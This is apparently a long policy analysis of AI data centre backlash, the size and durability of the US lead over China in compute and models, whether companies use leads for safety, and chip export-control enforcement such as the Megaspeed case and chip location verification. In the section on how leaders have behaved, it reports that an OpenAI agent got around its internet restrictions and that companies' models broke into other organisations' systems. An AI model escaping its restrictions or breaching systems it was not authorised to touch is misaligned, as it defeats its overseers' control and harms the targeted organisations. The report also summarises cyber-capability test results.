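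Supporters of data centres point to the benefits for communities. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business group, credits them with $9.1 billion of the state's economy and 69,600 jobs in 2025, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. The jobs figure includes construction work, much of which will end when the buildings are finished.

### Votes, bills and pauses

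Ohio's voters were not persuaded, and on 3 November they went against data centres in all 21 local measures they decided. Eleven of these were bans, which passed with an average of about 73% of the vote. In Piqua, voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre. Results nationwide were similar, though the counts differ. WOWO reported that 44 of 47 local measures had gone against data centres, with two undecided, while The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives 40 of 41.

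These places chose to hold a vote, usually because someone had proposed a project or residents had organised, so they are not a fair sample of the country. Exit polls cover more people. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as being about "AI and data centers", so some of these voters may have been thinking about AI rather than data centres.

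Voters also call many issues a "major factor". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but about nine in ten said the same of the cost of living and of government corruption. CBS also found that the economy came first when voters had to pick one issue. The clearest finding is that 76% of NBC's respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community, but someone can hold that view and still want the country to build more of them elsewhere.

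In an August survey of 1,000 adults reported in The Conversation, 65% opposed a local data centre, including 52% of Republicans. When people explained their views in their own words, environmental harm was the most common reason, at 28%. Utility costs were mentioned by 10%, fewer than the 13% who distrusted AI or the industry behind it. Campaigners who put power bills first may be overlooking other reasons for the opposition.

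State politicians have acted too. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted 473 bills on data centres in the 2026 legislative sessions, including those in Congress. About 11% offered incentives to build, down from 32% in his earlier count. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group. Most of the bills will fail. By the end of July, legislators had passed 47 bills or resolutions, none of them federal. Sixteen of these imposed new rules and nine cut existing incentives. Bernard doubts that such modest measures will slow construction much.

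The proposals to stop building altogether have had mixed results:

| Place | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Moratorium of more than a year on large data centres | Passed in April 2026; the governor vetoed it |
| New York | One-year moratorium on new data centres | Governor Kathy Hochul's policy since July 2026 |
| Texas | Halt to new state permits | The governor announced it, but some permits still went out |
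| Ohio | Constitutional ban above 25 megawatts | Campaigners are collecting signatures for a 2027 vote |
| US Congress | National moratorium until AI safety and labour laws pass | Introduced |

Texas Governor Greg Abbott called his state the "epicenter of AI development" a year before he announced the pause. After the announcement, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the automatic system that produced them. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had called it a pause "in name only" and promises a moratorium on construction.

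Ohio's proposed limit of 25 megawatts is about a fiftieth of the power supplied for computing at Colossus 2, so it would rule out sites far smaller than those that train frontier models. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, the group behind the proposal, had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000. The group's organiser, Austin Baurichter, wants a moratorium of at least twelve months without exceptions, and dismissed the governor-elect's plan for a "conditional" one as "political doublespeak".

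### Building as part of the race

The third complaint accepts that large data centres matter to security and draws the opposite conclusion from it:

1. Countries and companies build partly because they expect their rivals to build.
2. A large site is easy to see, so it gives rivals a reason to build more.
3. The chips lose value quickly, so their owners are in a hurry to use them and have less time for safety tests.
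4. All sides then reach dangerous systems sooner, with little change in who is ahead.

O'Leary gave an example of the second step when he presented Stratos as a message to China. The White House did something similar when it opened the Genesis Mission order with talk of a race for global dominance. The Institute for Progress worries about how competitive pressure affects protection against theft. The same pressure probably affects safety testing, which also takes time and money.

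The main uncertainty is how much China's plans depend on American ones. American restraint could slow both countries if Chinese leaders build more whenever the United States does, but it would only shrink the American lead if they would build as fast as they can anyway. China had its own reasons to develop advanced chips before the export controls of 2022, which suggests that at least part of its effort would continue whatever the United States did.

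The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress adopts comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labour protections. The pause would also give companies that want to build a reason to support safety laws. Bernard calls the bill one of the most severe proposals in the country. He also finds that fear of AI motivates some local activists but is almost absent from state bills, so most of the laws that legislators are passing were not meant to slow the AI race.

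A ban on new construction would also take effect slowly, because existing data centres would keep running. Colossus 2 can already perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, on the assumptions used earlier for a gigawatt site. An international limit on training runs would restrict the dangerous activity more directly, but negotiating one would be much harder than adopting a building ban, which one country can do alone.

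### If one place stops building

Industry groups answer that a halt just sends construction elsewhere. When Maine's legislature passed its moratorium, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said it would show companies that the state was willing to put a "blanket ban" on an unpopular business. Supporters of data centres warned that developers could avoid Maine, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026). *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that New York's pause prompted a different fear, that Democrats in other states would copy it.

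A project that moves away is a success for people who object to noise or the loss of farmland, but close to a failure for those who want to slow the race. The Carnegie model of data centre profits gives some support to the industry's warning, because a year's delay would move the United States down several places in its ranking. But the model estimates where a site would earn most. It does not track what companies have done after a ban, and many could move to another American state.

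Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that stopping construction does not by itself hold companies accountable. This is especially true of AI safety, because a company that cannot build in New York can still release a dangerous model trained in Tennessee.

Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalise US companies that build data centres overseas, according to The Conversation. But over the past year his administration has approved chips for American companies to use in the UAE.

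## Does more compute give a lasting lead, and is the lead used for safety?

Supporters and opponents of new data centres mostly agree that more compute puts a country ahead in AI. Supporters usually add that the leading country can be careful without falling behind. Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the first claim. The best evidence on the second is how companies and governments have behaved while the United States was ahead.

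### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure a lead in months by finding the date when a leading model first scored as well as the follower does now. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

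Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap, though Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were three months behind on average, and in May 2026 that the gap since January had been four months.

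The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and warns against applying the result to other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer cyber estimate from October.

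| What was compared | Follower | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, average since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 | Epoch AI |
| General index, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| Hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The length of the gap between open models and the frontier depends on how it is measured. Open models lag by four months, which corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

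The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its report, V4 Pro matched American models about two months older. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before seeing any results, found that V4 Pro matched an American model eight months older. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, or train on the answers by accident, so the private results deserve more weight.

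Popularity is an even worse guide. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba's had 1,449, according to Stanford HAI (2026). If those points work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. Most everyday questions are probably too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

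Impressions of the American lead can shift quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

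Within a week of the release, British and American officials had tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous to a poorly defended company.

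### What a compute advantage should be worth

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can train an equally good model once better methods have cut the compute required to a tenth. How long this takes depends on the yearly gain in efficiency:

- lead in years = log(compute advantage) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)
- If a given capability takes 3 times less compute each year, a tenfold advantage is worth log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.
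- At 6 times less each year, it is worth log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

Egan's figure, a halving every eight months, comes to 2.8 times a year. Researchers' estimates of the rate vary widely, partly because some developers use their compute much less efficiently than others. A follower that matches an inefficiently trained model appears to have made a huge gain in efficiency. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower on the ECI.

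The United States probably has more than ten times China's computing capacity. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16 to 1. At that ratio, if the United States still has the three-quarters of world capacity it had in May 2025, China would have about 5%.

The formula above omits the follower's own chip purchases. If both countries' compute grows 3.3 times a year, the pace at which the record for a single site has grown since August 2024, the ratio between them stays the same. But the follower reaches the leader's old position much sooner than the formula gives, because the gains from its larger clusters and better methods multiply.

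| Assumption | Lead from 10 times the compute | Lead from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain of 3 times a year, follower's compute fixed | 25 months | 30 months |
| Efficiency gain of 6 times a year, follower's compute fixed | 15 months | 19 months |
| Efficiency gain of 3 times a year, compute growing | 12 months | 15 months |
| Efficiency gain of 6 times a year, compute growing | 9 months | 11 months |

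All of these are longer than the four to eight months in most of the measurements. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in an analysis by the Institute for Progress, where a 16-fold advantage implied a lead of about 13 months but the real lead was about half that.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Its successor, K2.6, passed GPT-5's score about eight months after GPT-5 came out.

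The calculation implies that the follower never catches up if the ratio of compute holds. No Chinese model has led the ECI since 2023, so the American lead has lasted in that sense. But it has stayed short, which means a Chinese company will probably have a model in less than a year that can do anything the best American model can do today.

### Why the real gap is smaller

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a company with a tenth of the compute might keep up. Each works only if it helps that company more than the one with more compute, since a method both can use leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

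A company with less compute might invent better methods. DeepSeek has done this several times, and a shortage of chips is a strong reason to try risky ideas that could save compute. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, not final training runs, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. American companies with plenty of compute developed both the first reasoning models and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

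Copying a method is faster than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Methods spread because people change jobs, talk to each other and publish, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. But American companies also read Chinese papers, and a company that learns a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

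Of the three, distillation most favours the company behind, because only that company has a stronger model's outputs to learn from. It doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller copies perform worse. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62.1%, and the smallest distilled model scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

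That guess would roughly explain the mismatch. If distillation makes a follower's compute four times as effective, a 16-fold compute disadvantage becomes fourfold. With efficiency tripling each year and compute growing on both sides, the lead then falls from about 15 months to about seven.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation and adds that loopholes in the export controls have let Chinese companies use American chips. It believes that closing both routes could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end fits the calculation, but the upper end would require slower gains in efficiency, a larger advantage in compute, or AI systems that speed up their owners' research enough to make the lead self-reinforcing. Anthropic sells the models that it accuses Chinese companies of copying, so it would profit from a crackdown. China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot "entirely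 unfounded".

Some of the apparent closeness may come from companies distilling towards particular benchmarks, which produces a model that does well on those tests and worse elsewhere. This would fit CAISI's results for DeepSeek, but it probably does not explain all of the closeness, because V4 Pro was only about eight months behind across CAISI's full set of nine benchmarks, two of which were not public.

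China's own chips are unlikely to be the explanation yet. Huawei's Horinger data centre has only about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with a combined capacity of 2 million H100s. Huawei's total annual shipments of Ascend chips would be a much better guide than one data centre to how long China's shortage will last.

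Money and electricity constrain Chinese companies less than chips do. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and major Chinese companies about $102 billion. This 7.5-fold gap is much smaller than the 16-fold gap in compute. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian, a GovAI researcher, argues that the extra electricity mostly helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips and cannot replace the advanced chips they lack (in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

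The next year should provide a better test than any of these estimates. Washington has restricted the rental of chips abroad, and American companies are trying to stop distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months. If it grows to a year or more on private tests, rented chips and copied outputs probably kept Chinese companies close. If it stays near six months even though Chinese companies have less access to both, they must be gaining efficiency faster than the calculation assumes, and a large advantage in compute is worth less than its supporters think.

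### "The LLM Mirage"

A lead on a general index may also be the wrong thing to measure. Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that US officials came to treat training compute as a measure of how dangerous a system is because they can count chips but not intentions. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research, but object to using it as a measure of weapons risk.

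Their best evidence comes from the battlefield, where Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on small Nvidia boards with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. A dataset of Chinese origin called Zhousidun trains models to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Researchers have also used AI built for drug discovery to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds. Export controls on frontier compute would not have prevented any of this.

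Gupta and Reddie also blame the focus on compute for the reversals in US policy. Officials never defined the "weaponisation" they wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show that a change in the rules would make it more or less likely. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. The debate over selling H200s to China likewise became one about business and competitiveness.

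They would start from effects instead, and define a system as a weapon if someone intends to use it to cause harm or gain an unequal advantage in a conflict, or if it could immediately do either. Government testers would check whether models can carry out specific dangerous tasks, such as designing a new toxic molecule or writing working code for a cyberattack, and would vary the data, the methods and the hardware. A chipmaker would have to lend its new chip to the testers to get an export licence. If the tests showed that a dangerous task needed only mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds.

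The definition is wide enough to cover software for planning military supplies, so officials would still have to choose what to regulate. The paper acknowledges that developers could train for these tests, as they do for others. If testers confirmed that a cheap board can guide a drone, the result would be accurate and useful to generals, but export officials could hardly control every such board.

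Defenders of compute controls can reply that small targeting models were never the main concern. Anthropic wants to keep China behind in systems that could do the work of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and it argues that a lack of compute is what holds Chinese developers back. The tests of K3 give this reply some support for hacking, because the models that took over their targets came from the companies with the most compute, though those companies have other advantages too.

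Military uses therefore differ in how much compute they need. A country's total computing speed, which Clancy and Naugle use to measure national power in AI, is a poor measure of its strength in drones but a better measure of its ability to run thousands of hacking agents. Even for hacking, limiting a country's compute mainly delays it. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Testers could settle much of this dispute by giving the same military and hacking tasks to models trained with very different amounts of compute and seeing where more compute stops improving the results.

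### What a lead is supposed to buy

The safety argument for staying ahead is that a lead gives a company or country time to stop and fix a dangerous model. If its nearest rival is six months behind, it can stop for almost six months and still be in front. Without a lead, any pause lets a rival that may be less careful move ahead. IFP makes this argument when it recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so that the United States has more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research.

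In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. He wrote that slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over China, so he wants that lead to be "as large as possible".

David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, gave much the same estimate of the lead as Amodei but drew the opposite conclusion. The United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", he said, "so really, every month counts". Amodei would use a lead of that size to allow time for caution, while Sacks saw it as a reason not to lose any time.

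Qian doubts that a larger lead would make the United States more willing to slow down. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be before it felt able to do so, and nobody had a clear answer. Tests showed China behind throughout the past year, yet people kept describing it as catching up or even winning, often because of its electricity, engineers or data. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

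Several companies also share the American lead over China. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, much closer than any of them was to Alibaba. If Anthropic alone paused development for three months, the United States would stay ahead of China, but Anthropic would probably fall behind OpenAI. The American lead can give companies time for safety work only if they slow down together or the government makes them.

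### How the leaders have behaved

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for developing potentially dangerous models, used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the theory that a lead makes it easier for a company to be cautious. It also means that the commitment is weakest when competitors are close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

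Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work that summer. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

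These pauses are evidence that leading companies will give up time for safety. But they are short compared with the lead, since two weeks is about a fourteenth of six and a half months, and they came after the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' systems or escaped their restrictions. OpenAI might well have paused even without a lead, because of the legal and commercial risks of another break-in. A pause planned in advance, to finish safety work before training a stronger model, would be better evidence that a lead makes companies more cautious.

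Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to slow down. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He also wants the United States to stay ahead, so his position is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington wants a lead so it can use it for safety.

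A country can use a lead for safety without pausing training or reaching an agreement with China. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from a model with no safeguards. This requires software companies to repair weaknesses faster than the followers catch up, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that they already have little time to spare.

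### The share of compute spent on safety

If companies use a lead for safety work, we would expect them to devote some of their chips to it. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged that over four years it would give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of compute. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of what it has at the start is less than 1% of its total three years later.

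Current estimates of how companies divide their compute don't list safety separately. Qian quotes figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected post-training, the refinement of a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, to take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Developers use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to make it better at programming, often in the same training run. A company could honestly report a large or a small share for safety depending on how it classified such runs.

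It would be more useful to count only the chip-hours spent on testing for dangerous abilities, examining how models work inside, and experimenting with new ways to control them. If developers published that figure every quarter, outsiders could see whether it rises when the lead over China grows. They could also track how often companies release new models. If the lead grew to a year while companies released models as fast as before and spent the same share of computing on safety, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a lead makes developers more cautious. The strongest evidence for it would be a government that named in advance the lead at which it would slow down, and then slowed down when it reached that lead.

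## Do the export controls hold in practice?

Chinese developers have kept using advanced American chips since the United States began restricting chip exports in October 2022. Some of that use was legal and some was allegedly criminal, and BIS has since changed its view of which uses of rented chips were legal. A count of smuggled chips would therefore cover only part of the compute that reaches restricted users.

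### How the compute gets through

The most familiar way around the controls is resale, in which a company in a third country buys chips openly and someone sends them on to China without a licence. In November 2025, US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly doing this through Thailand and Malaysia, according to a House committee's account in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

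Shell companies can hide the real buyer from a supplier that checks only the name on the order. C4ADS, a nonprofit that examined transactions from 2022 to 2025, found that buyers had used shell companies, research initiatives and shipments through other Southeast Asian countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Companies can rent access to chips in overseas data centres without any illegal shipment. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Department in November 2026 about reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Customs checks could not have caught this, because the chips stayed at their declared locations. The November 2026 rule now requires licences for much of this rental business.

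Officials can also license chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved licences for Alibaba to buy 75,000 chips and Tencent twice as many. The Pentagon now lists both buyers as Chinese military companies. Neither had received any of these chips by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

### How many chips

Officials and reporters quote figures that measure very different things. The last column of the table assumes that a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. This is only a rough guide, because prices vary by model and year.

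| Value | What it covers | Chips at $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 million | Nvidia chips that C4ADS traced along regional trade routes | About 340 |
| Over $160 million | Attempted smuggling in charges reported by December 2025 | Over 4,000 |
| "Billions of dollars" | Alleged smuggling in six US investigations, as of November 2026 | At least 50,000 |
| At least $4.6 billion | All Nvidia hardware imported by one company, Megaspeed, from 2023 to November 2025 | About 115,000 |

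The smallest figure is a minimum, because C4ADS could count only the transactions it found. The largest figure includes hardware that may never have left the data centres it was bought for. The two figures from criminal cases depend on how hard prosecutors look for smuggling, so they could rise even if smuggling fell. None of the four is an estimate of the total number of chips smuggled into China.

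Researchers can also look for missing chips by subtracting the chips with known owners from world production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, and it attributed 1.12 million of those to China. These were not necessarily all smuggled, since they may include the A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before the 2023 rule.

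The alleged quantities are large enough to matter for frontier training. Under the assumptions used earlier, 50,000 H100s in one cluster would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Chips that arrive in small lots and go to different owners would be much less useful for this.

### The prosecutions

The criminal cases have grown quickly. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported charges involving more than $160 million. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. By 16 November, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

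Some of these charges may fail in court, but they show that investigators can trace chips through several countries and identify the people involved. An indictment is less of a threat to someone who stays in China, but it can still put middlemen in other countries out of business.

The joint statement also claims an eighteen-fold increase in Commerce's export control penalties over the Biden administration. This is weak evidence about enforcement on AI chips, because the figure covers every kind of controlled product and a few large settlements could account for most of the increase.

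### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes an October 2025 New York Times investigation into Megaspeed's purchase of roughly $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors, which it allegedly made available to Chinese customers or re-exported to China. Megaspeed later became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

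The two allegations are legally different. Shipping the chips to China would have needed a licence, but renting them to Chinese customers, who reportedly included Alibaba, was not in itself illegal as most companies then understood the rules.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. The joint statement reports all of this and adds only that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

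NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* relays a fuller New York Times account of the handover. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce investigators for information about the case, saying that Jeff Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had authorised him to contact them. The investigators refused to meet him, and Kessler told them to keep following the rules strictly.

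IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* reports that some investigators feared the contact with Nvidia could compromise the case, because they had not ruled out the company as a subject. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to suspend its work and took over in late 2025. Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance. The reporting does not establish that Nvidia's email caused the transfer, or that Kessler told anyone to share information or change a finding.

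The handover may still have caused a delay. Prosecutors have to prove a crime, whereas Commerce can put a company on the Entity List if it judges that the company is acting against US security interests. Other agencies reportedly proposed listing Megaspeed, but Commerce did not do so until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the site visit and ten days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025.

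Commerce listed seven companies that day: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries, one Thai subsidiary, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to Alibaba. Apex lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through one of the Malaysian subsidiaries, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

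Experts disagree about how much the listing achieves. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, pointed out that Commerce left off "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to many products made abroad with American technology. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, he expects the listing to have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and officials will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. That seems right for the best chips, but the missing label could matter more for weaker ones.

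Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It says that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no violations, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company counted every chip. Both statements could be accurate even if Chinese companies were using most of the compute, because a count of chips does not show who is renting them. The rentals could also violate BIS's 2023 rule under its new reading of that rule. The joint statement does not specify which rules Megaspeed may have broken or announce any charges against it. The Singaporean and US investigations were still open in late November.

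### Measuring where a chip is

Counting chips by hand is slow, and the count is out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. Location verification would let a computer do part of the work from a distance. A typical design works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number. The server signs it digitally so that the chip can confirm where it came from.
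3. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
5. The delay sets a limit on the distance, because the signal can travel only so fast.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds:

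- 10 × 200 km = 2,000 km for the journey there and back
- 2,000 km ÷ 2 = 1,000 km at most between the server and the chip

The chip is probably much closer than that, since cables take detours and the equipment at each end adds delay. A very cautious inspector would use the speed of radio signals through air, about 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds from a chip that should be just across the border in Malaysia, this shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 km away and too far for a reply that fast. The same result from a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because southern China is within 1,000 km of Hanoi. So the servers have to be near the approved data centres and far from the places where the chips must not go.

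A fast reply must come from nearby, because the signal can travel only so fast, but a slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection. A chip that does not reply might be in China, broken or switched off. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because someone who copied it could answer from an approved location while the chip was elsewhere.

Even perfect location verification would show only where a chip was. It would not show who was using the chip, who owned the customer, or whether the chip was training a model or recommending videos. It could therefore expose resale through third countries, but it would not detect a company in Shanghai renting a chip that stayed in a permitted country, whether or not the rental was lawful.

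In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. The company expected to introduce it on its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older generations, including the H100 and H200. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States a back door into secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies that they could.

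### The Chip Security Act

The proposed Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether anyone had diverted them. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be location signals, site inspections or statements by the company.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the original bill of May 2025 with those in the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman is a campaigner with no legal training, but quotes the bill at length. The last column assumes that the bill becomes law in December 2026.

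| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Require reports of tampering and of chips whose location cannot be confirmed | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

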